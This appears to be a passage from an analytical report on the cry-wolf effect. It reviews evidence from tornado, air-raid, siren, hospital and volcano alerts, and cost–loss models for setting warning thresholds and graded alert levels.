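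For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) completed 804 telephone interviews with households in 17 counties between 2008 and 2010, within about a month of a storm or tornado warning. They compared people's answers with their county's official false-alarm ratio over three years.

People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken any protective action, and the difference was largest for sheltering. Yet few of them seemed to know that the ratio was high. On a scale from 1 (never) to 10, 65% rated the frequency of false alarms in their area as 1 or 2, although more than half of the warnings were false in most areas. These ratings did not predict what people did.

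Lim and colleagues got a different result from four online surveys of 4,162 people in twelve southeastern states in 2016. Respondents guessed on average that 39% of local tornado warnings were false, but the actual average in their counties was about 87%. The correlation between the guessed and actual percentages was almost exactly zero. Neither the actual percentage nor the number of warnings predicted whether people had acted.

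The regression results are easier to compare when the ratio changes by the same amount:

| Study | Response | Change in the odds of responding when the false-alarm ratio is 10 percentage points higher |
|---|---|---|
| Trainor and colleagues | Any protective action | 18% lower |
| Trainor and colleagues | Taking shelter rather than doing nothing | 39% lower |
| Lim and colleagues, surveys 1 and 2 | Any physical response, including collecting supplies | 6% higher (not significant) |
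| Lim and colleagues, surveys 3 and 4 | The same | 3% higher (not significant) |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because the 95% margins of error do not overlap. The first row is compatible with a fall of 6% to 29%, and the third with anything from a fall of 3% to a rise of 15%.

A better explanation is that the studies measured different things. The interviews found the biggest difference in sheltering, which matters most for survival. The online surveys counted collecting supplies as a response and included reactions to tornado watches, which are less urgent than warnings. People who have experienced many false alarms might still look for a torch but not go down to the basement. If half of residents normally shelter, a 39% cut in the odds would reduce that share to about 38%, which is within the range the casualty figures would require.

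The margins of error in the telephone study are also too narrow, because the false alarm ratio had only 17 values, one for each county. Any other difference between those counties or their storms could have produced the pattern. For example, the researchers included the year of the storm when they averaged the ratio, so a storm that produced a tornado lowered its own county's ratio. Such a storm probably also gave people more reason to shelter than one that produced no tornado. The regression allowed for the number of tornadoes in the county but not for the strength of the storm. Judging from the reported fit statistics, the regression also used only about 370 of the 804 interviews. Trainor and colleagues urge "significant caution" in interpreting the result.

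Residents can remember that nothing happened after the last few warnings without knowing the official false alarm ratio. Of the people in the online surveys, 21% said they had not acted because a previous experience suggested they were safe, and only 11% because they doubted the alert. But personal experience is a poor guide to small differences between counties. The average county in the online surveys had about 13 warnings in five years. A resident would expect about three real tornadoes among them if the ratio were 75%, and fewer than two if it were 87%. Few people could tell these records apart, which suggests that at least part of the link between the official ratio and behaviour comes from other differences between the counties.

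People also disagree about what a false alarm is. In the interviews, 41% described a reasonable warning of an event that did not happen, which is close to the official meaning. Another 35% described a warning issued without good cause, and 7% thought of siren tests or faults. People surveyed about how often false alarms happen are therefore counting different things.

The link between perceived false alarms and behaviour is just as unsettled. In the online surveys, people who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted, possibly because people who take shelter are more likely to notice when no tornado comes. Lim and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Jauernic and van den Broeke that found the opposite.

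False alarms may weaken people's responses to warnings by lowering trust. According to Lim and colleagues, Ripberger and colleagues found in 2015 that both false alarms and missed tornadoes lowered trust in the National Weather Service, and that people with less trust said they would respond less to future tornadoes. These responses were to hypothetical storms, and stated intentions can be mixed. After a false alarm, 58% of Lim and colleagues' respondents said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions, but 44% said they would be more critical of it. They mainly felt relief and gratitude, and reported no more anger than during the warning.

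False alarms probably make some people less likely to shelter from tornadoes. The size of the effect is uncertain, and the casualty estimates are best treated as an upper range.

### Hurricane evacuations

Trainor and colleagues list several studies in which earlier false alarms had no significant effect on the decision to evacuate, even though leaving the coast for a hurricane is a much greater burden than an hour in the basement and a false alarm might be expected to cause more resentment. One of these studies is *Crying Wolf*, in which Dow (1998) presented research by her and Susan Cutter on how residents responded to two evacuations of the South Carolina coast in 1996. Hurricanes Bertha and Fran had both seemed to be heading there, but both came ashore in North Carolina. Trainor and colleagues say that most research on floods and other hazards has also found no cry-wolf effect.

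South Carolina's residents had good reasons not to blame the forecasters. Both hurricanes were real and damaged a neighboring state, so the evacuations were more like near misses than groundless alarms. People can also follow a hurricane on television for days and judge the danger for themselves. But two evacuations in one season are limited evidence, and residents might respond differently after six unnecessary evacuations.

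### Air-raid alerts in Ukraine

Ukrainians have had far more alerts than the residents of any American county. Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, studied more than 3,000 air-raid alerts between March and September 2022, using anonymous location data from 17 million phones, about 60% of the country's connected population. For each alert, they compared how far people moved in the ten minutes before it with how far they moved in the half hour after. People could hardly know the minute of an alert in advance, so a sudden jump in movement was almost certainly a response to it.

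The jump was large in the first months of the war and much smaller from July to September. Van Dijcke and colleagues considered several possible reasons:

- **People went to nearby basements instead of moving across town.** The phones' altitude should then have kept dropping after alerts. It dropped in the spring, but by late summer it hardly changed.
- **People sheltered indoors behind two walls, as the government advised.** That was not an option for people who were travelling or away from home, and their response fell just as much.
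- **People learned that many alerts were false.** The response should then have held up better where recent alerts had been more accurate. The researchers split the alerts by the local false-alarm ratio over the previous two weeks. The response fell about equally in both halves.
- **People grew tired of alerts.** By the later months, the response had fallen further where people had spent more time under alert in the previous three weeks.

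The researchers conclude that the cause was mainly fatigue, which affects the choice of remedy. A higher threshold would help if people had learned to distrust the alerts, but if they were tired, shorter alerts covering smaller areas might help more, even if the same share were false.

The evidence against learning is weaker than it looks, because people may have learned something other than the local false-alarm ratio. An alert can cover a whole region, and even when an attack follows, very few people are near it. The study's figures imply about 3,600 recorded civilian casualties over the period, or roughly one per alert. If an alert covers a million people, each faces a risk of about one in a million. The risk was much higher near the front, and records miss some victims. But someone far from the front could reasonably conclude after a few months that an hour in a basement was not worth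 it, whether or not recent alerts had been accurate. People 275 km further from the front did respond about half as strongly. The evidence for fatigue is also modest, since the researchers call the extra decline among people with long exposure only "marginally greater".

Whatever the cause, the weaker response probably led to more deaths. Van Dijcke and colleagues estimate that there would have been between 1,269 and 1,617 more casualties if no one had responded to the alerts, so the alerts prevented a quarter to a third of the casualties that would otherwise have occurred. They also estimate that 8% to 15% of the recorded casualties would have been avoided if people had kept responding as they did at first. These estimates assume that the link between movement and casualties stayed the same after the early months.

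### Sirens in Israel

Israelis reported much higher compliance in the 2026 war with Iran, despite many alerts. Ynet's *Want to take a shower?* counted more than 13,000 sirens nationwide on the first day and between 2,400 and 4,000 a day soon afterwards. In a survey of 1,000 people in late March, Myers-JDC-Brookdale's *Preferences and Protective Spaces among the Israeli public during Operation “Roaring Lion”* (2026) found that 82% said they always or usually went to a protected space when a siren sounded. About six in ten of the reasons given by those who did not always go concerned motivation or risk, such as tiredness, reluctance to get up at night or a belief that a missile was unlikely to hit them.

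The Israeli and Ukrainian figures aren't directly comparable, because one comes from a survey and the other from phone data, and people tend to overstate in surveys how well they follow official advice. The survey gives no earlier figure, so it can't show whether compliance had fallen. It does show that the kind of shelter people have makes a large difference. About 93% of people with a reinforced room in their flat or a shelter on their floor usually went to it, but only half of those with no shelter usually moved to the safest place available, such as a staircase.

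### Hospital monitors and air-traffic control

Hospital staff can become less sensitive to alarms when there are too many of them, which is usually called *alarm fatigue*. *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment* reports that up to 85% of the alarms in intensive-care units are false, meaning that they require no treatment. One children's hospital had 5,300 alarms a day, of which 95% were false, so about 265 a day needed attention. The main cause of the false alarms was that staff had not adjusted the alarm limits to suit the patient's condition.

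These figures show how many alarms nurses have to ignore, but not how often they miss real ones as a result. Slower responses in a unit with many alarms could also come from nurses having too many patients. The experiments with alarm operators are better evidence that a high share of false alarms reduces responses, though the participants were not looking after patients.

A study of air-traffic control measured how controllers responded to *conflict alerts*, which warn that two aircraft may come too close. Researchers examined the radar tracks around 497 alerts at five facilities, and about 47% of the alerts were false. Controllers at the facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond to them late. A plausible reason is that controllers watch the aircraft themselves, so they can check an alert within seconds and may already have seen the problem. But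 with only five facilities, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

Other air-traffic systems have much worse records. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts for aircraft flying between airports were a nuisance, as were 91% of the warnings that an aircraft was too low. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 conflict alerts over eleven months in West African airspace, and experts judged 313 of them false. Controllers there saw about one alert a day but a real one only every five or six months, so good results at 47% are little reassurance about such a system.

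### One dramatic false alarm

The false missile alert in Hawaii in January 2018 was a single error, but it terrified people. UC Irvine (2019) describes a study of 1.2 million tweets posted between six weeks before the alert and 18 days after it by 14,830 people who probably lived in Hawaii. Anxiety in the tweets rose throughout the 38 minutes before the correction, and for some people it stayed high for at least two days. Some people did not know whether to believe the correction.

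The study measured fear, not compliance, and no second missile alert has shown how people would respond.

A false alert in Israel comes closer to a test. On 26 October 2024, the national earthquake system mistook a planned military explosion for a magnitude 5.2 earthquake and sent its first public alert to more than a million people. Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner (2026), in *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert*, surveyed 1,043 people soon afterwards, including some who had not received the alert. Most people still wanted to follow earthquake advice and were fairly tolerant of false alerts. They were less tolerant of false earthquake alerts than of false missile alerts, even after a year of almost daily missile alerts. People may forgive false alarms more readily when they already believe in the danger. Like the Hawaiian tweets, these answers don't show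 what people would do in a real emergency.

### When the effect appears

Frequent alarms have been shown to weaken responses, but only at very high frequencies. In Ukraine, responses declined most where people had spent the most time under alert, and they also weakened in laboratory experiments with dozens of alarms in an hour. At low frequencies the effect is doubtful. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, which is less than one hour per person. Israel has since reduced each person's time under alert by sounding alerts for small zones. A mother in Tel Aviv told Courthouse News (2026) that her family spent less time in shelters than in the 2025 war, when each alert covered the whole city.

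The Israeli shelter figures suggest that people comply less when responding is burdensome, but it is only **conjectured** that the burden also makes them react more strongly to false alarms. The conjecture is reasonable, since someone injured on the way to shelter has a reason not to go next time. *Injuries while seeking shelter during air raid sirens* counted 1,155 ambulance responses during sirens in the Israeli wars of 2021 and 2023, for injuries and anxiety that the missiles did not directly cause. But hurricane evacuations were the most burdensome responses, and they showed no clear cry-wolf effect. Testing the conjecture would require comparing people who had the same record of false alarms but different burdens in responding.

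Relying on a single source of warning may also make a cry-wolf effect more likely, but this is conjecture. Coastal residents could watch the hurricane forecasts, and air-traffic controllers could look at their radar, and neither group showed a cry-wolf effect. Ukrainians heard the same basic alert from the app, social media and sirens, with no other evidence to check it against, and their response fell. These groups also differed in how often they had alarms and how much danger they faced, so the comparison can't show whether the number of sources made the difference. More senders don't necessarily help. After a survey of 3,000 New Zealanders, researchers suggested that confusion over who sends earthquake alerts could make people feel that the alerts are crying wolf, according to Scimex's *Very few people get to safety after hearing Google's earthquake warnings*.

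The harm from leaving a false alarm unexplained is also **conjectured**. Trainor and colleagues noted that the National Weather Service had no means of telling the public that a tornado warning had been false, or why. Insurance Journal (2023) reports that when a misplaced test message set off an earthquake alert in Ridgecrest, California, in 2019, the cancellation ended with "If you protected yourself, well done". It seems sensible to present taking cover as the right decision even though no earthquake came.

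None of these studies tested whether explaining a false alarm changes how people respond to the next warning. The closest evidence is about explanations given before an alert. On days when the Ukrainian government also announced that it had credible intelligence of Russian attacks, people responded about 50% more strongly than usual to local alerts. But these days were mostly around national holidays, when people may have expected attacks anyway.

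## Adjusting the threshold for lost credibility

The cost–loss rule assumes that everybody acts on a warning. If false alarms make people less likely to respond, each one also means that fewer people take cover when a real disaster comes. The best threshold is then higher than C/L. How much higher depends on how sharply false alarms reduce compliance, which the studies of tornadoes and air raids left uncertain.

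### When a stricter threshold wins

Suppose that 10 disasters come in 1,000 days. Each causes a loss of 100, which people avoid entirely if they heed a warning, and heeding one costs 1. A forecaster can choose between two thresholds:

| Threshold | Hits | False alarms | False-alarm ratio | Total loss if everyone complies | Total loss if 50% comply under the low threshold and 90% under the high one |
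|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 | 81 | 90% | 190 | 595 |
| High | 7 | 7 | 50% | 314 | 383 |

If everyone heeds the warnings, the low threshold is better. Its 90 warnings cost 90 and its one miss costs 100, for a total of 190, while the high threshold's three misses alone cost 300. But if only half of the people heed the low threshold's frequent warnings and nine in ten heed the high threshold's rare ones, the high threshold is better.

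At full compliance, the low threshold saves 810 of the 1,000 in losses that the disasters would otherwise cause, and the high one saves 686. Savings fall in proportion to compliance, so the low threshold is better only if compliance under it is more than 85% (686/810) of compliance under the high one. If 90% of people heed the high threshold's rarer warnings, more than about 76% must heed the low threshold's warnings for it to save more.

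The margin is this narrow because the high threshold still catches most of the disasters. If it caught only four and gave two false alarms, the low threshold would remain better until compliance with its warnings fell to about half the rate for the high threshold.

### Roulston and Smith's formula

Allowing for people's memory of earlier alerts dates back at least to Paté-Cornell's *Warning Systems in Risk Management* (1986). *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) gives a simple version that begins with Aesop's villagers. Responding to an alarm costs six people an hour's work each, at $10 an hour, and protects three sheep worth $200 each, so the cost–loss ratio is $60 to $600, or 10%. The boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks a wolf is at least 10% likely, and up to 90% of his alarms could be false. In the fable, the villagers stop responding after two or three false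 alarms.

If the probability of the event is p and a share q of people comply, the expected cost of issuing a warning is

qC + (1 − q)pL

The first part is the cost of protection for those who act, and the second is the expected loss for those who don't. Roulston and Smith then let compliance depend on the threshold w, and so on the false-alarm ratio (which they call the "false alarm rate"):

q = w^λ

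The number λ measures how intolerant people are of false alarms. At λ = 0 everyone always complies, and the best threshold is C/L as before. The larger λ is, the faster compliance drops as the threshold falls.

The easiest case to solve is one in which the forecaster gives every probability from 0 to 100% equally often and protection costs almost nothing. The share of losses that falls on days with a warning is then 1 − w², and the share averted is w^λ(1 − w²). This is largest at w = √(λ/(λ + 2)), which for λ = 1 is 1/√3, or about 58%. With a cost–loss ratio of 1%, the results for several values of λ are:

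| λ | Compliance at a threshold of 1% | Best threshold | Compliance at the best threshold | Total cost, compared with a threshold of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1% | 100% | the same |
| 0.2 | 40% | 30% | 79% | 52% lower |
| 1 | 1% | 58% | 58% | 37% lower |
| 3 | almost 0 | 77% | 47% | 18% lower |

Roulston and Smith note that 58% is close to the 60% at which the British Met Office issued its early warnings of severe weather. Imperfect compliance could justify such a high threshold, which looks wrong under the plain cost–loss rule, but only weakly. Severe weather is rare, and forecasters seldom give it a high probability. When Roulston and Smith allowed for this, 60% was the best threshold only if λ was perhaps above 3, and raising the threshold to that level cut costs by less than 5%. People that intolerant of false alarms respond only to near-certain forecasts, which are very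 rare.

A λ of 1 is also a harsh assumption. In the simple case, compliance falls by 20 percentage points for every 10-point rise in the false-alarm ratio and reaches zero when half of the warnings are false. The steepest estimate from the tornado interviews was a fall of about 12 points, starting from 50%. If people instead matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true, as most of the students in Bliss's experiment did, the best threshold in the same case would be 33%.

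Roulston and Smith themselves advise issuing probabilities, so that forecasters need not guess people's costs or tolerance for false alarms. Experiments partly support this. Bolton and Katok found that the cry-wolf effect was about equally small whether people saw a probability alone or with a recommendation. Adding a probability to an instruction may therefore reduce the cry-wolf effect somewhat, as a higher threshold would, though a siren can't convey a probability.

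### Trust over a thousand years

In Roulston and Smith's formula, compliance is fixed once the forecaster picks a threshold. Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2022), in *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness*, let compliance change with experience. They simulated 1,000 years of floods in a town behind a levee and issued a warning whenever the forecast chance of a flood passed the threshold. Trust in the warnings, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.1 after a hit, fell by 0.1 after a false alarm or a miss, and stayed the same when there was neither a warning nor a flood.

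In the model, preparedness is the average of trust and the town's memory of past floods. Memory jumps after a damaging flood and then halves every 25 years. When a warning comes, a fully prepared town avoids 80% of the damage, a half-prepared one about 55%, and an unprepared one none. In one run, several false alarms between years 430 and 440 reduced trust. A flood in year 452 then did more damage than it did in a version of the model without trust, although the forecasters had correctly warned of it.

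In the model without trust, when protective action was free, the best threshold was close to zero because false alarms did no harm. Adding trust made the best threshold fairly high, even though action was still free. Sawada and colleagues call the difference an "implicit cost" of false alarms.

Trust mattered more where floods were rare. With the lowest levee tested, the study's settings produce a flood about every two and a half years, so memories stay fresh and forecasters have many chances to regain trust. With the higher levee used for comparison, a flood comes about every 20 years, so memories fade between floods and a run of false alarms may not be offset by a correct warning. When forecasts were accurate, the best threshold also depended more on how people reacted to errors, since an accurate forecaster can move the threshold without causing many more errors.

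The equal steps of 0.1 are the weakest part of the model. In the long run, trust grows only if hits outnumber false alarms and misses combined, so any service with a false-alarm ratio above 50% ends up with almost no trust. Both thresholds in the worked example would fail this test, and so would American tornado warnings, about 75% of which are false. Yet 58% of the people in Lim and colleagues' surveys said that a false alarm had made them more likely to heed the next warning. For trust to hold steady at a ratio of 75%, a hit would have to add three times as much trust as a false alarm takes away. Sawada and colleagues concede in *Socio-meteorology* (2021), an earlier version of the paper, that data do not fully support their treatment of trust.

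### When the authority foresees the reaction

People may also distrust a warning because they suspect the sender's motives. Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi (2019), in *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation*, model this as a game between an authority and an evacuee. The authority sees a detector that reads either "threat" or "quiet" and is sometimes wrong, then decides whether to order an evacuation. The evacuee sees only the order, works out how likely a threat is from when the authority would give that order, and decides whether to leave.

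Rigos and colleagues give an example in which a threat occurs on one occasion in 2,000 and anyone caught in it loses $1.5 million. Leaving removes 99% of the danger. It costs the evacuee $200 and the authority $100, plus $20 for giving the order. They report a cry-wolf effect when the detector is right 80% of the time, but their figures don't produce one. Even for someone with no information, staying adds about $740 to the average loss, which is more than the $200 cost of leaving, so the evacuee should leave on every order.

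The effect does appear if leaving costs the evacuee $1,000. After a "threat" reading, the chance of a real threat is about 1 in 500 and leaving saves nearly $3,000 on average, so both sides want an evacuation. After a "quiet" reading, leaving saves about $186, which is more than the authority's $120 but far less than the evacuee's $1,000, so only the authority wants one.

If the authority gave orders only after "threat" readings, the evacuee would always obey. But the authority could then gain by also giving orders after some "quiet" readings, and the evacuee knows this. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour, the authority orders an evacuation 68% of the time and the evacuee obeys 23% of those orders. The evacuee leaves before only about 21% of real threats, compared with 80% if the authority could commit to giving orders only after "threat" readings.

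Compliance is low in this game because the two sides disagree about when leaving is worthwhile, not because people are confused or tired of alarms. A better detector solves the problem. At 90% accuracy, leaving after a "quiet" reading saves only $83, so the authority has no reason to order it. Rigos and colleagues also recommend announcing drills as drills. Publishing the threshold in advance should help for the same reason, if outsiders can check that the authority keeps to it.

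An authority that cares about its reputation may distort its warnings. *Warning Against Recurring Risks* (Alizamir, de Véricourt and Wang, 2020) models an agency that plays down threats when its reputation is low and sometimes exaggerates them when it is high. The agency discloses everything it knows only when its reputation is in between.

### How good the estimate of compliance must be

The false-alarm ratios in the worked example are 40 points apart. Applying the tornado studies' estimates to that gap gives the following results:

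| Estimated effect of false alarms | Low threshold, if 90% comply under the high one (loss 383) | Low threshold, if 50% comply under the high one (loss 657) |
|---|---|---|
| None, as in Lim and colleagues' surveys | 90% comply, loss 271 | 50% comply, loss 595 |
| Trainor and colleagues, any protective action | 80% comply, loss 350 | 31% comply, loss 748 |
| Trainor and colleagues, taking shelter | 55% comply, loss 551 | 12% comply, loss 901 |

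The low threshold is better in three of the six cases. In the middle row, the answer depends on how many people comply with the rare warnings to begin with. Extending the estimates over 40 points is itself a guess, so a forecaster can't use these studies to choose a threshold.

Newer research on floods suggests that false alarms have a real effect. Kotani, Ogawa and Matsushima (2026), in *Does flood early warning performance affect flood damage?*, found that deaths, injuries and property losses in the Japanese floods of 2018 were higher where the false-alarm ratio had been higher. They found no clear effect of missed floods. But the study covers one disaster, and places that receive many warnings may also be more dangerous.

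Other evidence suggests that misses do reduce trust, as Ripberger and colleagues found for tornadoes. If the extra misses under the high threshold cut compliance with its warnings from 90% to 80%, the low threshold needs only 68% compliance to do better. Late warnings can also reduce trust. In *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (2026), a study of phone alerts during a 2025 earthquake in Turkey, most of the people who came to trust the alerts less had received them after the shaking. Among those who felt no shaking, 398 trusted the alerts less, but 1,022 said their trust had not changed. A forecaster who waits for stronger evidence to avoid false alarms will send more warnings too late.

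American tornado forecasters have already accepted a lower hit rate in exchange for fewer false alarms. In *Why are we less likely to get timely tornado warnings?* (MPR News, 2017), an official confirmed that they were concentrating more on reducing false alarms. *NWS Tornado Warnings* (Kennedy, Brooks and Correia, 2019) found that the false-alarm ratio and the hit rate both fell significantly from 2012 in regional records covering 1986 to 2017. Harold Brooks told MPR News that he was "agnostic" about whether the new emphasis was a good thing. The change is a gain only if enough additional people now take shelter, and neither source shows that they do.

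A public warning about terrorism, like a military alert, can look like a false alarm because it deterred an attack. *Public Warnings in Counterterrorism Operations* (Bakshi and Pinker, 2018) points out that people may then respond less to later warnings. Raising the threshold to restore credibility would prevent warnings like those that had worked.

Warners also have a personal reason to prefer a high threshold. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants, which found that people were reluctant to warn about unlikely but large risks because they expected blame if nothing happened. An agency that raises its threshold to protect public trust should therefore be able to show how far it expects compliance to fall otherwise, because without that estimate it may only be protecting itself from blame.

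Softening people's reactions to false alarms may be easier than avoiding false alarms. In *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, a study on the Japanese island of Kyushu, Watanabe, Kotani and colleagues (2026) found that people who thought more of the warnings were false were less likely to evacuate. The link was weaker among those who felt positively about false alarms, and the researchers suggest encouraging people to treat false alarms as evacuation drills.

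### Early notice for specialists

Forecasters can raise the threshold for public warnings and still alert specialists to weaker signals. Hospitals, dam operators and fire services can often prepare at low cost, so forecasters can give them the evidence earlier, along with the probability of a disaster. In the worked example, 76 signals pass the low threshold but not the high one, and two of them precede disasters. If preparing cost specialists 0.2 each time and averted 30 of the loss in each of those two disasters, they would save 60 at a cost of about 15. The total loss with a high public threshold would fall from 383 to 338.

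Specialists can tire of false alarms too, as nurses do. Early notice to specialists may also become public, as the hazard map for Nevado del Ruiz did within two days. People who learn that officials kept quiet about a known danger may lose more trust than they would after a false alarm, so an agency should say openly that it warns specialists first and explain why.

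## Replacing one alarm with graded alert levels

Giving specialists early notice already creates a two-level warning system. A *graded alert* extends this to several levels, each tied to its own actions. Elazar did something similar in October 1973, when he took cheaper precautions without calling up the reserves.

### A threshold for each step

Suppose that an attack would cause a loss of 100 and that a government can add three measures one after another:

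| Measure | Added cost | Added loss averted | Worth taking above a probability of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforce the front | 0.5 | 30 | 1.7% |
| Partial call-up | 3 | 40 | 7.5% |
| Full call-up | 10 | 20 | 50% |

The threshold for each step is its own cost–loss ratio, the cost it adds divided by the additional loss it averts. The full call-up has a high threshold because the cheaper measures already avert 70 of the loss and it averts only 20 more. The government cannot avert the remaining 10.

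The average cost of each policy, including the attack, depends on the probability:

| Probability of attack | Do nothing | Reinforce | Partial call-up too | Full call-up too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | **1.0** | 1.2 | 3.8 | 13.6 |
| 5% | 5.0 | **4.0** | 5.0 | 14.0 |
| 20% | 20.0 | 14.5 | **9.5** | 15.5 |
| 70% | 70.0 | 49.5 | 24.5 | **20.5** |

A government that could only order all its measures at once would pay 13.5 to avert a loss of 90, so its threshold would be 13.5/90, or 15%. It would do nothing at 5%, though reinforcing the front is worthwhile at that level, and it would order a full call-up at 20%, though a partial one is enough.

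Suppose that in 1,000 weeks the probability is 0.1% in 940 of them, 5% in 40, 20% in 15 and 70% in 5. On average, the two systems compare like this:

| | One alarm | Three levels |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 14 | 52 |
| Cost of the false alarms | 182 | 81 |
| Total cost, including attacks | 629 | 499 |

The three levels produce almost four times as many false alarms but cut their total cost by more than half. This saving depends on people still obeying the full call-up after dozens of minor false alarms.

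An extra level is worth having only if its threshold lies between those of its neighbours. If the partial call-up averted only 5 and full mobilization another 55, their thresholds would be 60% and 18%. In that case, the government should skip the partial call-up and go straight from reinforcement to full mobilization at about 22%.

The right level also depends on how severe the event would be. Lecture slides from the University of Bristol (2013) give these total losses for three warning colours:

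| Warning | Quiet | Small event | Medium event | Large event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Yellow | 6 | 2 | 2 | 51 |
| Red | 20 | 20 | 15 | 30 |

If the only possibilities are quiet and a large event, yellow beats green above a probability of 11%, and red beats yellow above 40%. If they are quiet and a medium event, yellow beats green above 43%, and red is never worthwhile. A yellow warning could therefore mean a small chance of a large event or a moderate chance of a medium one. A yellow warning before a quiet day has a loss of 6 points, 5 of which are a penalty for needless alarm. Without that penalty, the threshold for a yellow warning of a large event would fall from 11% to 2%.

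### What people must do at each level

Working systems differ greatly in what follows from a change of level:

| System | Levels | What follows from a higher level |
|---|---|---|
| American DEFCON | 5 (peacetime) to 1 | Military commands must raise their forces to a set state of readiness |
| Volcano alert levels | Usually four or five | Often a larger exclusion zone or an evacuation, depending on the country |
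| British weather warnings | Yellow, amber, red | Stronger advice to the public, with no legal duty |
| Japan's Nankai Trough advisory | Two | Checking supplies at the lower level, a week's evacuation of some coasts at the higher |
| World Health Organization (WHO) | Emergency, pandemic emergency | Recommendations that do not bind governments |

DEFCON has the tightest link between level and action, because military commands plan the steps beforehand and a single order starts them. Commands can be at different levels, as in October 1962, when the bomber command was one alert level higher than most other American forces.

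Weather forecasters often use a single rule to decide when to warn. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) gives the example of warning for gusts above 90 km/h whenever their probability is at least 10%. Britain's Met Office instead chooses a warning's colour from a grid of likelihood against impact, and marks the box that applies. The marked box shows whether a yellow warning means likely minor disruption or an unlikely disaster, which the colour alone doesn't. CREDIBLE's *Using weather forecasts to optimally issue severe weather warnings* describes a research project to make the system more transparent and tailor it to different users. Tailoring makes sense under the cost–loss rule, since a road-salting crew and a school have different costs and should act at different probabilities.

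Japan's advisory covers the Nankai Trough, an undersea fault zone off its southern coast. Officials estimate the chance of an earthquake of about magnitude 8 or more at around one in a thousand in a normal week. After a magnitude 7 earthquake in the zone, the chance rises to one in several hundred, and officials ask people to check their supplies and escape routes. After a magnitude 8 earthquake that breaks only part of the fault, it rises to between one in ten and one in twenty, and officials ask people to leave coasts that a tsunami would reach too quickly for them to escape. The chance at this level is about 20 times that at the lower level, so a measure that gives the same protection can reasonably cost about 20 times as much.

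The government issued the lower advisory for the first time on 8 August 2024, after a magnitude 7.1 earthquake. No larger earthquake followed, and the advisory ended after a week. During that week some resorts closed their beaches, trains slowed on part of the line between Tokyo and Osaka, and the prime minister cancelled a trip abroad. The government had left many details to local authorities and companies, and some took measures much more expensive than checking supplies.

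A separate advisory for the coast of northern Japan has only one level. It dates from 2022, and the reason for it was a magnitude 7 earthquake two days before the disaster of March 2011. The authorities issued it in December 2025 and again in April 2026, and no larger earthquake followed either time. The city of Rikuzentakata, which the 2011 tsunami largely destroyed, then sent a questionnaire to 1,000 adults, and 47% replied. The local newspaper's account, by 菅野 (2026), in *認知度は58％まで向上 北海道・三陸沖後発地震注意情報 市がアンケート結果公表*, gives these results:

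- 58% had known of the advisory before April, about 19 points more than in the survey after the December advisory.
- 34% checked their emergency supplies, 30% checked where and how to evacuate, and 25% stayed ready to flee.
- 31% did nothing in particular.
- 90% thought the advisory should continue.

People who ignored the questionnaire were probably more likely to have done nothing. Still, most of those who answered took at least one easy precaution and did not resent the false alarm. The head of the city's disaster office expects people to get used to the advisory. He is watching whether they make a habit of checking their supplies or come to assume that nothing will happen.

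These advisories are much less disruptive than Japan's earthquake early warnings, which give people seconds to take cover. In October 2026 the early warning system mistakenly reported a magnitude 9.9 earthquake. Japan's weather agency cancelled the warning within minutes, but it still disrupted trains in parts of the country, according to People's Daily Online's *Japan weather agency apologizes for mistakenly issuing "9.9-magnitude" earthquake warning* (2026).

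For years the WHO had only one formal alarm, the "public health emergency of international concern". In January 2020 its emergency committee could not agree on whether the new coronavirus qualified. The committee complained about the yes-or-no choice and suggested an intermediate level. The WHO declared the emergency a week later. Amended health regulations, in force since September 2025, added a "pandemic emergency" above the existing alarm. The new tier helps to separate a worldwide pandemic from a regional outbreak, but officials who are unsure whether an outbreak deserves the first alarm still don't have the intermediate level that the committee suggested.

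### Volcano levels before eruptions

The best record of how graded alerts perform comes from volcanoes. Winson, Costa and colleagues (2014), in *An analysis of the issuance of volcanic alert levels during volcanic crises*, compared alert levels with the dates of 194 eruptions at 60 volcanoes in 11 countries between 1990 and 2013. The observatories handled those eruptions as follows:

| What the observatory did | Share of eruptions |
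|---|---|
| Never raised the level | 39% |
| Raised it only after the eruption began | 39% |
| Raised it, then lowered it before the eruption | 3% |
| Raised it beforehand, but not to the top | 14% |
| Raised it step by step to a suitably high level | 5% |

Observatories had raised the alert level before only 19% of eruptions. The figure was about 30% for larger eruptions, which tend to give longer and stronger signals. It was 14% at volcanoes with one or two nearby seismometers, and 43% at volcanoes with three or four and better measurements of gas and ground movement.

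About a third of all the alerts had no eruption within 30 days. That share is low partly because it includes alerts issued after an eruption had begun, which could not be false alarms. Without those, Winson and colleagues' figures imply a false-alarm ratio of nearly 60%, which is not high considering how many eruptions came without an alert. Closing a crater trail is often worthwhile even when an eruption is far less than 40% likely, so many observatories probably waited too long to take that small first step. Winson and colleagues also recommend raising levels more freely.

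Some of the misses were unavoidable or harmless. Small steam explosions may give no detectable signal, so a lower threshold would not catch them. At Sinabung in Indonesia in 2013, scientists did not raise the alert to the highest level even when ash rose 7 to 10 kilometres, because few people were in danger. They waited until the lava dome was likely to collapse, when an evacuation would be useful. Comparing alert levels only with eruption dates can make a sensible decision like this seem a failure.

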